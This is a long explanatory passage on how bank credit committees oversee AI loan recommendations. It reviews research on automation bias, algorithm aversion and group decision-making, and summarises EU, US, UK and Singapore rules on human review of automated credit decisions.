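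A committee with several days to read its papers ought to do better than the students, who had only ten seconds to notice a gauge in the red and nothing of their own at stake. But professional pilots made both kinds of error too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who explained their decisions after a simulated flight were also likely to "remember" warning signs that had not been there. If bankers do the same, a committee member may honestly tell an auditor that the accounts confirmed the AI's debt figure when they did not.

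### Where the 26% comes from

People discussing human oversight often say that wrong computer advice makes wrong decisions 26% more likely. The figure probably comes from *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review focused on health care. Goddard's doctoral thesis describes the review in more detail. Of 13,821 papers, 74 qualified, and Goddard pooled the results of only the four with the best and most similar methods. In three of these, clinicians read electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated or handwritten orders for children's drug infusions.

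When the computer was wrong, clinicians who saw its output made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those who worked without it. After weighting the four studies, Goddard estimated the ratio of the two risks at 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

The 26% is therefore not the share of wrong advice that people accept. Clinicians erred on more than half of these cases, largely because the cases were hard; the error rate was already 42% without the wrong advice. The advice added about 12 percentage points, which means it misled roughly one in five of the clinicians who would otherwise have been right.

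Four other studies in the review asked clinicians for an answer, let them consult a computer and then asked again. The clinicians switched from right to wrong in 6% to 11% of cases. These percentages are low partly because they count every case, including those where the computer was right and those where the clinician was wrong to begin with. In one of these studies, consulting the system raised the share of right answers from 29% to 50%, but 7% of cases went from right to wrong, which means the clinicians gave up about a quarter of the right answers they had started with.

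The share of wrong advice that reviewers accept also varies a lot within medicine. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. Clinicians can check such a diagnosis against the heart tracing, which may be why they did not accept the other three-quarters.

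*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment at the other extreme, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' share of correct ratings dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%. The most experienced readers' share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience protected them only partly. A lender's software should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, but that could make its staff even less watchful, because Goddard found that complacency tends to increase when a system is highly reliable but not perfect.

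### When people distrust the machine

Other researchers have found the opposite tendency, which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named algorithm aversion in 2015. In some of their experiments, people forecast how well students would do on an MBA programme and could tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to human ones. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less willing to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They forgave a person's errors more readily than the model's.

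People sometimes obey machines too much and sometimes reject them too quickly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) offers a partial explanation for why both happen. Researchers have mostly found automation bias, or too much obedience, in diagnosis, where a person could in principle check the answer, such as whether a gauge is in the red, and algorithm aversion, or too quick a rejection, in predictions of what people will do, where every forecaster is bound to be wrong some of the time.

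A credit committee faces both kinds of task in the same meeting. It has to judge facts, such as whether the software copied the debt figure correctly, and predictions, such as whether the company will default. If the pattern holds in banks, members will tend to accept the figures, which they could check, and dispute the default score, which may well be better than their own guess. The bank would probably be better served if they checked the figures more and disputed the score less.

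People can also follow advice selectively. In experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people to make decisions about school teachers using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, which had 904 participants, they followed advice from either source more often when it agreed with an ethnic stereotype. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which had 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal over an algorithm used to check childcare benefits.

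Most studies of automation bias lack this comparison with a human expert. They compare computer advice with no advice, so they can't show whether people defer specifically to machines or to anyone who gives them an answer. A committee may be just as ready to accept a misread debt figure from a junior analyst. If so, the software is no worse in this respect, though one fault in it can affect every paper the committee reads.

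De-Arteaga and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that experienced staff can notice a machine's errors in real work. They studied the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016 a model gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or more, the model flagged the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

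A software fault set some of the model's inputs to zero by mistake, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later calculated the correct scores. Workers overrode the mandatory flag, by not investigating, in 43% of the reports that carried it by mistake and 34% of all reports that carried it. The difference is real but fairly small, and a bank would want a wider gap between its catch rate and its false veto rate.

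The workers did better at spotting risks that the score understated. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. After a visit, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The call workers could probably spot these cases because they heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, where the figures were correct even when the model's inputs were not. They had also done the job for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues say it is uncertain whether people who join after the software arrives will do as well. A bank has the same problem if its new analysts have never put a company's accounts into a template by hand.

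The score still influenced workers, who investigated 71% of high-risk reports after the model arrived, up from 58% before. Gsenger and Strle (2021), in *Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion*, cite the writer Virginia Eubanks's observation that child-welfare caseworkers in Pennsylvania tended to move their own estimates of risk towards the model's. People can adjust to a model in general and still reject its worst mistakes. In the hotline study, a score was "wrong" only if it differed from what the model should have shown, so a misjudgement the model made about a family using correct data would not have counted as an error.

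### Worse than the better of the two

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, and results were better in creative tasks. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Lenders normally adopt a model because they think it predicts better than their staff, so they are mostly in the second situation.

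Results vary considerably around this average, and the loan evaluators who beat both the algorithm and their own unaided judgement show that a lender can be an exception. Most participants in such experiments also have only the information the AI has. The result therefore applies better to a committee that reads only an AI-drafted paper than to a banker who has visited a borrower's factory.

Almost all of the experiments in the meta-analysis predate the spread of large language models, which write their advice in fluent prose and can answer questions about it. Medicine again has the best evidence on professionals. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on using language models for second opinions, summarises two randomised trials. In the earlier trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians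 with conventional resources. In the later trial, on treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 took longer but scored higher than those without it, though they did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone.

### Fluent advice with citations

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system more like the ones banks are buying. It searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then writes an answer with links to its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then read the system's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and gave a final answer.

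Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse with the system than without it. One can calculate from the published counts how they did when the system was right and when it was wrong.

| | System right (644 decisions) | System wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing its answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

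The system alone was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so the physicians would have done better on average by copying it. If we treat them as reviewers who could veto its answers, they caught 34% of its errors and rejected about 10% of its correct answers. In the earlier loan example, where 3% of recommendations were bad, a veto with those rates would just cover its costs before the reviewers' pay. This evidence comes from dermatology rather than lending, but it involves professionals using a recent kind of AI, and their catch rate was far below the 100% that a diagram of the approval process implies.

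The table also shows why a catch rate can be low. The physicians knew the answer to only about half of the questions the system got wrong, compared with almost three-quarters of the others. Questions that are hard for the machine tend to be hard for people too. A bank that estimates its reviewers' catch rate from their general accuracy will therefore get too high a figure.

When the physicians started with the right answer and the system contradicted it, they kept their answer 65% of the time. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the system's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it.

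The physicians had good reason to take the sources seriously. When a majority of those who rated a question thought that a source supported the system's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But the errors that remain are convincing because a source seems to support them. Credit papers that give a page reference for every figure could have the same effect. Most of the references will be sound, and a reviewer who has checked a few may stop before reaching a debt figure that does appear on the cited page but belongs to another company.

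There were only 48 decisions in which a physician was right and the system was wrong. The researchers also didn't randomly assign which answers had convincing sources. A physician who had already begun to believe the system may have read its sources more generously, so the sources may have seemed to support the answer partly because the physician was changing their mind.

Training in how language models work does not seem to remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had planted serious mistakes in the suggestions that one group received, and that group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse than that of physicians who received correct suggestions. The gap therefore combines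 the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

Compared with the simulators of the 1990s, language models seem to have changed which errors reviewers accept more than how readily they accept them. The students followed an instruction even though the evidence against it was on the same screen. The physicians were good at resisting wrong answers when the evidence looked weak, but accepted them when the system supplied evidence of its own.

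### Are two people harder to fool than one?

A bank might hope that several people will catch wrong advice that one person would miss. Goddard's review excluded studies of group decisions, but Skitka and Mosier tested this idea with 144 students in the flight simulator. Forty-eight flew alone and 96 flew in crews of two. In each crew, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot did multiplication problems in place of a real co-pilot's other duties. Both were responsible for watching the instruments.

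*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reported that crews and solo performers were equally prone to commission errors (following wrong automated advice) and omission errors (missing problems the automation didn't flag). Participants averaged 3.25 commission errors and 1.85 omission errors out of six opportunities for each. Training that explained automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

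At the average rate, someone flying alone follows wrong advice 54% of the time. If two people checked independently and either could stop the mistake, both would miss it 0.54², or 29%, of the time. The crews would then have made about 1.8 commission errors instead of 3.25, and about 0.6 omission errors instead of 1.85. An experiment with 48 crews might not detect a small benefit, but it would probably have detected improvements this large.

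The co-pilots had to do arithmetic and had never worked with their partners, so real crews might do better. A parallel study at NASA used professional pilots and also found automation bias in two-person crews. But it had no comparable group of pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot made a difference.

In 2023, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues compared how individuals and small groups used an AI model to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on the AI more than the individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. The groups were also more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong recommendation.

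Simple voting can produce part of this effect, as Condorcet's eighteenth-century work on juries implies. Suppose that five committee members judge a piece of wrong advice independently and the majority decides. If each member accepts it 65% of the time, as the students in the simulator did, the committee will accept it 76% of the time. If each member accepts it only 25% of the time, as with the heart tracings, the committee will accept it 10% of the time. Majority voting therefore reduces errors when members are right more than half the time, but increases them when members are usually wrong.

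None of these experiments involved a bank committee. Bankers on a committee know each other, have their names in the minutes and can send a proposal back, all of which could help them reject wrong advice. They also discuss the proposal before they vote, which the simulator crews hardly had time to do. Whether discussion helps depends on what people bring up.

### How a doubt gets lost in a meeting

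Groups spend most of their time on what everybody already knows. Suppose the AI's paper on the packaging company lists four strengths, and all five committee members have read it. Each member also knows one weakness that the others don't. For example, one has heard about a problem with the finance director, and another knows that the largest customer has started to pay late. Each member sees four strengths and one weakness, and is inclined to approve. If they shared what they knew, they would all see four strengths and five weaknesses.

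Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus first tested it in 1985, with groups of students choosing between candidates for student president. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such experiments in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. They also mentioned shared facts far more than facts that only one member knew.

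AI did not create this difficulty, because committees also face it when a banker writes the whole paper. But a banker who spent a week on the paper probably learned things that didn't fit into it, and can mention them when somebody asks a question. A banker who received a finished draft after 15 minutes may have nothing to add, so more of what the committee knows is shared by all its members and less is known only to one of them.

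Seniority can deter people from voicing a doubt, even one that is clear in their minds. Aviation offers a rough test, because an airliner's captain outranks the co-pilot and the two take turns flying. *Flight Crew Teamwork and Decision-Making*, a study of serious airline events between 2000 and 2020, found that most occurred while the captain was flying and the co-pilot was monitoring. If only the flying pilot's experience mattered, we would expect the opposite. A plausible explanation is that captains correct co-pilots more readily than co-pilots correct captains. Researchers had noticed the same pattern in the 1990s, and it has persisted despite decades of teamwork training.

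The evidence is indirect, since captains choose who flies and may take the controls in bad weather. If deference is the cause, a committee has particular reason to worry when its most senior member speaks first and agrees with the AI, because a junior member who has found a misread figure must then contradict both the AI and the boss.

People also treat other people's use of a tool as evidence that it works. Gsenger and Strle describe an experiment in which participants solved mazes for money and could pay for an algorithm's help. The researchers told some participants that the algorithm was 75% accurate and others how many people had used it. The usage figures were more persuasive than the accuracy figure. In a committee, each member who agrees with the AI's recommendation may make it look better to the next member.

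Finally, a person who shares a job with others may put less effort into it. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it is one result of diffusion of responsibility, in which everybody assumes that somebody else will act. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a computer screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Comparing the figures in a forty-page credit paper with the accounts is also dull work, and each member of a committee can easily suppose that another has done it.

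People can rely on software as they would on a colleague who has already checked. In the first simulator experiment, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The experiment had 39 students, who completed the questionnaire afterwards, so it is hard to say whether the attitude caused the errors or the students were explaining what they had done.

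However, psychologists have known for a century that people often work harder when others are present, and a committee member who expects questions from colleagues has a reason to read the paper properly. How much care members take may depend on whether they feel personally answerable for the result. When Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, it had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. Still, it suggests that a committee can't rely on signatures to make its members read a paper.

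## What do the law and supervisors require?

A bank may have to keep human reviewers even if they catch few of a model's errors. Some laws give customers a right to a human decision, or to have a person reconsider an automated one, even if people predict no better than the software. Under other rules, the bank can automate as much as it likes but is responsible for the result. Whether a reviewer who approves everything out of habit satisfies the law depends on which of these rules applies, and often on whether the borrower is a person or a company.

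### When the score is the decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted fully automated decisions since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. It applies to banks, online lenders and credit agencies, but it protects only individuals, so the packaging company could not invoke it. An owner who personally guaranteed the loan might be able to.

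Lawyers had long worried about the word "solely" in Article 22, as Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes. A lender might try to avoid the rule by having an employee glance at each score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first ruled on the article's scope in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA ruling.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

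The Court held that calculating the score could itself be the automated decision. It gave "decision" a broad meaning that includes an estimate of someone's ability to repay. It also relied on the referring German court's finding that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, a poor score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, Article 22 applies to the agency that produced it.

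Otherwise, the CJEU reasoned, the agency would not owe the applicant an explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores.

Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the customer never complains. It exempts automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the customer, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the customer's explicit consent. Even then, the customer must be able to give their view, contest the result and have a person intervene. Data protection authorities read "necessary" narrowly, so a lender that could easily employ a reviewer has a weak claim to the contract exception. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending that exception to decisions that a person could have made.

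The ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another, but its reasoning seems to apply to a bank's own model too. In the earlier pool of 1,000 applicants, the model refused 300. If staff look at all 300 and approve 3, 99% of the poor scores end in refusal, which seems close to "almost all cases". If they approve 60, the figure is 80%. The Court set no threshold, and a high figure could simply mean that the model is usually right. A bank would therefore also need evidence of what its reviewers examined and whether they could have changed the result.

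Token human review does not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR, according to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

A committee that can only veto approvals has a worse problem, because the 300 refusals are fully automated no matter how carefully it reads the 700 approvals. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what Article 22 covers. If the bank relies on human review to comply, that review has to cover the refusals.

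A second ruling strengthened the right to an explanation. An Austrian telephone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was reached, as Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision* reported. The explanation must let the customer understand which personal data the company used and how, so providing a complex formula is not enough.

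### A person on request

Since 20 November 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, has given many European borrowers a broader right. It applies whenever the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, and does not depend on the word "solely". A consumer can invoke it even when a loan officer made a real decision and used the score as one input among several.

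The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that turns someone down has to tell them without delay. If it used automated processing, it also has to tell them about their right to human assessment and how to contest the decision.

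The directive works through national laws. Ireland's regulations took effect on 20 November, and the largest loan covered by the rules rose from €75,000 to €100,000, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). Austria's new act took effect the same day, according to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The Consumer Credit Amendment Act* (2026). The directive does not cover loans secured by a mortgage or loans to companies.

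Article 18 of the directive gives a reviewer more freedom to veto a loan than to reverse a refusal. A lender may make the loan only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed, so a reviewer who wants to reverse a refusal needs grounds for changing the assessment, such as income from a second job that the file left out. Article 18 has no matching rule that obliges a lender to lend. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026), the repayment test is stricter than Germany's previous one, which let banks make instalment loans unless they had serious doubts.

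The lender also has to use its veto before it signs the contract. After that, it can't cancel the loan on the grounds that it carried out the assessment badly, unless the consumer knowingly hid or falsified information. Lenders also can't use some kinds of soft information. They may not use social networks as an external source, so a reviewer who finds an applicant's expensive holiday on Instagram should not count it against them.

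This directive does not stop a lender from making the first decision by machine. But an employee who reviews that decision by running the same file through the same model and repeating its answer has hardly carried out a "human assessment". Article 18 does not specify the reviewer's qualifications or how much the reviewer must examine, and the rules are too new for courts to have settled the matter.

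The right also helps only those who use it. If 60 of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid, and 5% of the 300 ask for a review, the reviewers will see about 3 of the 60, so even perfect reviewers would leave the other 57 without a loan.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and the people who oversee them. It classes AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, but not AI that detects fraud or scores companies. Its duties for high-risk credit scoring were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

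Article 14 mainly concerns providers, the companies that develop these systems. They must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, which is more than a veto. The article names automation bias, and providers must enable overseers to stay aware of it. A separate article requires the bank that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

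These rules don't require a person to approve each loan. If the GDPR allows a bank to automate a decision, the bank can comply with Article 14 of the AI Act by having qualified staff watch the system and step in when necessary.

A bank clearly breaks the Act if its reviewer is an untrained clerk with no power to refuse. It is less clear whether the bank breaks it if the reviewer is well qualified, understands automation bias and still approves everything. Training about automation bias only partly helped in the flight simulator, so awareness is a weak safeguard. The Act sets no minimum catch rate for human reviewers and does not expressly require a bank to measure their catch rate. Much of Green's criticism of oversight policies therefore applies to the Act.

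### What European bank supervisors expect

Company loans come under banking supervision. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on loan origination have applied to new consumer and business loans since June 2021. Banks and national supervisors must make every effort to comply, and a supervisor that does not intend to comply must explain why.

Under the guidelines, each bank should document who may make credit decisions and within what limits, including the limits on any automated model. The bank should understand a model's data, assumptions and weaknesses, check the quality of its output regularly, and have procedures for overriding it and referring cases to someone more senior. The bank can give authority to a committee or individual staff, and automate decisions within set limits.

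The guidelines contain no specific rule that a human must decide, so a committee that signs every paper unread would not break one. A supervisor could still criticise the bank for weak credit controls, especially if the bank had told the supervisor that the committee was its main safeguard.

The Authority's separate guidelines on internal governance are unusual because they explicitly address vetoes. A bank may, but need not, give its chief risk officer the right to veto decisions made below board level, including loans. If it does, it should define the scope of the veto, the procedure for escalation or appeal, and the board's part in it. This applies whether or not AI produced the recommendation. Ruta Merkeviciute's 2026 remark about checks along the whole chain is a sign of the Authority's thinking, but it has no legal force.

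### American guidance on challenging the model

US federal law gives a refused borrower no general right to a human decision. Bank supervisors have concentrated on whether banks manage their models well. Their main text was a 2011 letter called SR 11-7 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

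SR 26-2 keeps the idea of effective challenge, which means critical analysis of a model by people with enough expertise to criticise it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The 2011 letter listed much the same qualities under the headings of incentives, competence and influence.

A credit committee's veto differs from effective challenge because it can stop a loan without correcting the model. Suppose a model underestimates the risk of lending to restaurants, and the committee vetoes 40 restaurant loans in a year. The model will still underestimate the risk of the next one. Effective challenge would mean that a qualified person finds the fault and has the model corrected. The committee can help, since the guidance encourages model users to give feedback and question unexpected results.

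Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can act if poor management of models leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks can choose the form of the review, and the guidance places more weight on rigorous validation than on how a bank organises its risk department.

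The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the same guidance, says the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance also excludes simple fixed rules. For the packaging company's loan, it would cover the model that estimates the chance of default. It would not cover a fixed rule that refers every loan above $1 million to the committee, or the agents that write the credit paper in which the committee reads about the model's score. The bank's general risk management is supposed to cover the rest. The agencies said they would ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

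### The duty to give reasons

American law is stricter about what lenders must tell applicants they refuse. Under Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refused consumer is entitled to the specific, principal reasons. The lender can't merely say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The duty dates from the 1970s and applies to lenders of every size, whatever technology they use.

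Businesses with revenue above $1 million, presumably including the packaging company, have weaker rights. The bank has to notify the company within a reasonable time, but it has to give written reasons only if the company asks for them in writing within 60 days.

The official commentary on Regulation B covers decisions that combine a score and human judgement. If the applicant fails the model, the reasons given for refusal must relate to the factors the model scored. If the applicant passes the model but a person then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band and a person then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages.

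A veto therefore changes what the bank has to disclose. If the committee refuses the packaging company because the finance director is about to resign over the accounts, the bank has to name the factor that led to the refusal and can't send a list of the model's least favourable inputs instead. It doesn't have to explain how or why that factor counted against the company, so the notice might mention concerns about financial management and leave out what the member heard at lunch.

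This also makes an unexplained veto risky. If the minutes record only that the committee declined the loan, whoever prepares the notice has to guess the reason. A language model drafting the notice could easily produce a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the vote. Earnest settled allegations in Massachusetts that included sending inaccurate refusal notices.

The duty to give reasons does not require human involvement, so a committee that approves AI recommendations without scrutiny can still satisfy it. A machine that refuses an applicant on its own also complies if it reports its reasons accurately. A committee that gives the wrong reasons breaches the duty, however carefully it deliberated.

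The 2026 amendments to Regulation B have not removed lenders' duty to give reasons. They cover disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself imposes the duty, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could not abolish it by rewriting its regulation.

### The OCC on "super intelligence"

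SR 26-2 left a gap for generative and agentic AI that lasted about six months. On 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners on banks' use of "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI following an executive order. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

The framework distinguishes two kinds of human control, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. With a human on the loop, which is closer to a veto, a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The bank can choose between them according to the consequences of an error, how easily it can reverse the action, how independently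 the system works and how many cases there are.

Of the American documents, the OCC's supervisory framework deals most directly with rubber-stamping. The reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or stop what the system does, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. Just clicking a button to approve may not count as meaningful oversight. Capacity is a useful addition to the usual list because even a competent reviewer with enough authority can't properly review 300 files in a day.

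Human involvement can also affect how risky a use of AI appears. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples place real-time credit decisions in the top risk tier, "critical", and AI-assisted underwriting one tier lower. A bank could therefore cite its human underwriters to justify lighter controls. If those underwriters approve everything the system recommends, the bank has put the system in the wrong tier. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) advises that banks may need to prove the oversight their risk assessments rely on, and that records of approvals and interventions can help.

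But the framework does not bind banks. The OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it, and departing from it is not by itself grounds for a formal finding that a bank must fix something. Its influence will depend on what examiners ask and how much banks prepare for those questions.

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, criticised the framework, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group says the framework does not address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and leaves banks to work out how AI affects fair lending. It also argues that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

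The first complaint is only partly fair. A bank that can't explain a refusal already breaks Regulation B, and the framework makes explainability a factor in its risk tiers, with refusal notices as an example. However, an examiner can't tell from a risk tier whether the reasons in a notice are the true ones. Better Markets has separately called for independent audits of lending models, which could test that.

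The complaint about boards depends on how much weight one gives to the word "may". According to Morrison Foerster's summary, part of the framework says that the board and senior management may name accountable executives and set an appetite for AI risk. This gives directors a role, but it reads more like a suggestion than a responsibility. The same passage supports the charge of inconsistency, because elsewhere the OCC tells examiners that AI is not a separate category of risk and that banks need not define a separate appetite for it.

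### Britain and Singapore

Britain has moved away from the EU's approach since leaving. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets a lender automate a significant decision without meeting one of the three GDPR exceptions, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. The lender must tell the customer about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a lender that merely rubber-stamps an automated recommendation still owes the customer these safeguards.

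British bank supervisors, like American ones, look at how a bank manages its models. The Prudential Regulation Authority's expectations, in force since May 2024, apply to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. These banks should have the models independently validated and make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework for managing them, but the regulator does not expect a person to decide every loan.

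The Monetary Authority of Singapore published voluntary principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. Under these principles, firms should have an appropriate internal authority approve the use of AI in decisions, and should give customers a way to appeal and request a review. In November 2025 the Authority proposed fuller guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, covering human oversight and the duties of boards and senior managers.

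### Does any rule require a committee?

Some rules require a human to make the decision, some require human review when the customer requests it, and others require only that the bank can account for what it did.

| Rule | What it demands | Whom it binds | When it applies | Is a rubber stamp enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human decision, unless an exception applies | Organisations making significant decisions about individuals | Since May 2018 | No |
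| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Human review on request | Consumer lenders, through national law | Since 20 November 2026 | Probably not |
| UK data law | Human review on request for automated decisions | Organisations making significant decisions about individuals | Since February 2026 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People able to oversee and override the system | Providers, with related duties for lenders | From 2 December 2027 | Not if the reviewer lacks skill or authority |
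| European Banking Authority loan guidelines | Accountability, through documented authority and controls | EU banks, including for company loans | Since June 2021 | No specific ban |
| SR 26-2 | Accountability, through expert challenge to models | Mainly US banks above $30 billion; not enforceable | Since April 2026 | It does not cover reviews of single loans |
| Regulation B | Accountability, through specific reasons for refusal | All US lenders | Since the 1970s | Yes, if the reasons are accurate |
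| OCC framework | Nothing new from banks | No bank; it guides OCC examiners | Since November 2026 | Examiners may discount it |

Only Article 22 of the GDPR comes close to requiring a human decision, and its exceptions let many lenders automate decisions if they offer human intervention on request. Rights to human involvement mostly protect individuals, so for the packaging company's $5 million credit line, the bank mainly has to account for its controls and, in the United States, give reasons for its decision.

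None of these rules requires a credit committee. Larger banks in the EU and the United States must have a board risk committee, but it oversees overall risk and does not normally vote on individual loans. A single officer with the right skills, information and authority could meet every requirement for human review in the table.

The law occasionally requires a second person to check an AI system's output. When software identifies someone from a distance by their face or another biometric feature, the AI Act generally requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for credit. A bank that sends its large loans to a committee does so under its own policy and can decide how many members must agree.

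## How is a veto structure designed?

The law leaves a bank largely free to run its loan committee as it likes, so the bank has to write its own rules, preferably before it introduces AI software. In October 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, reported that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. When problems emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision, and rules added later left gaps in accountability.

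### A loan, a rule, a model or a limit

A credit committee usually refuses one loan at a time. A bank can also let people refuse a decision rule, a whole model, or any further lending of a certain kind.

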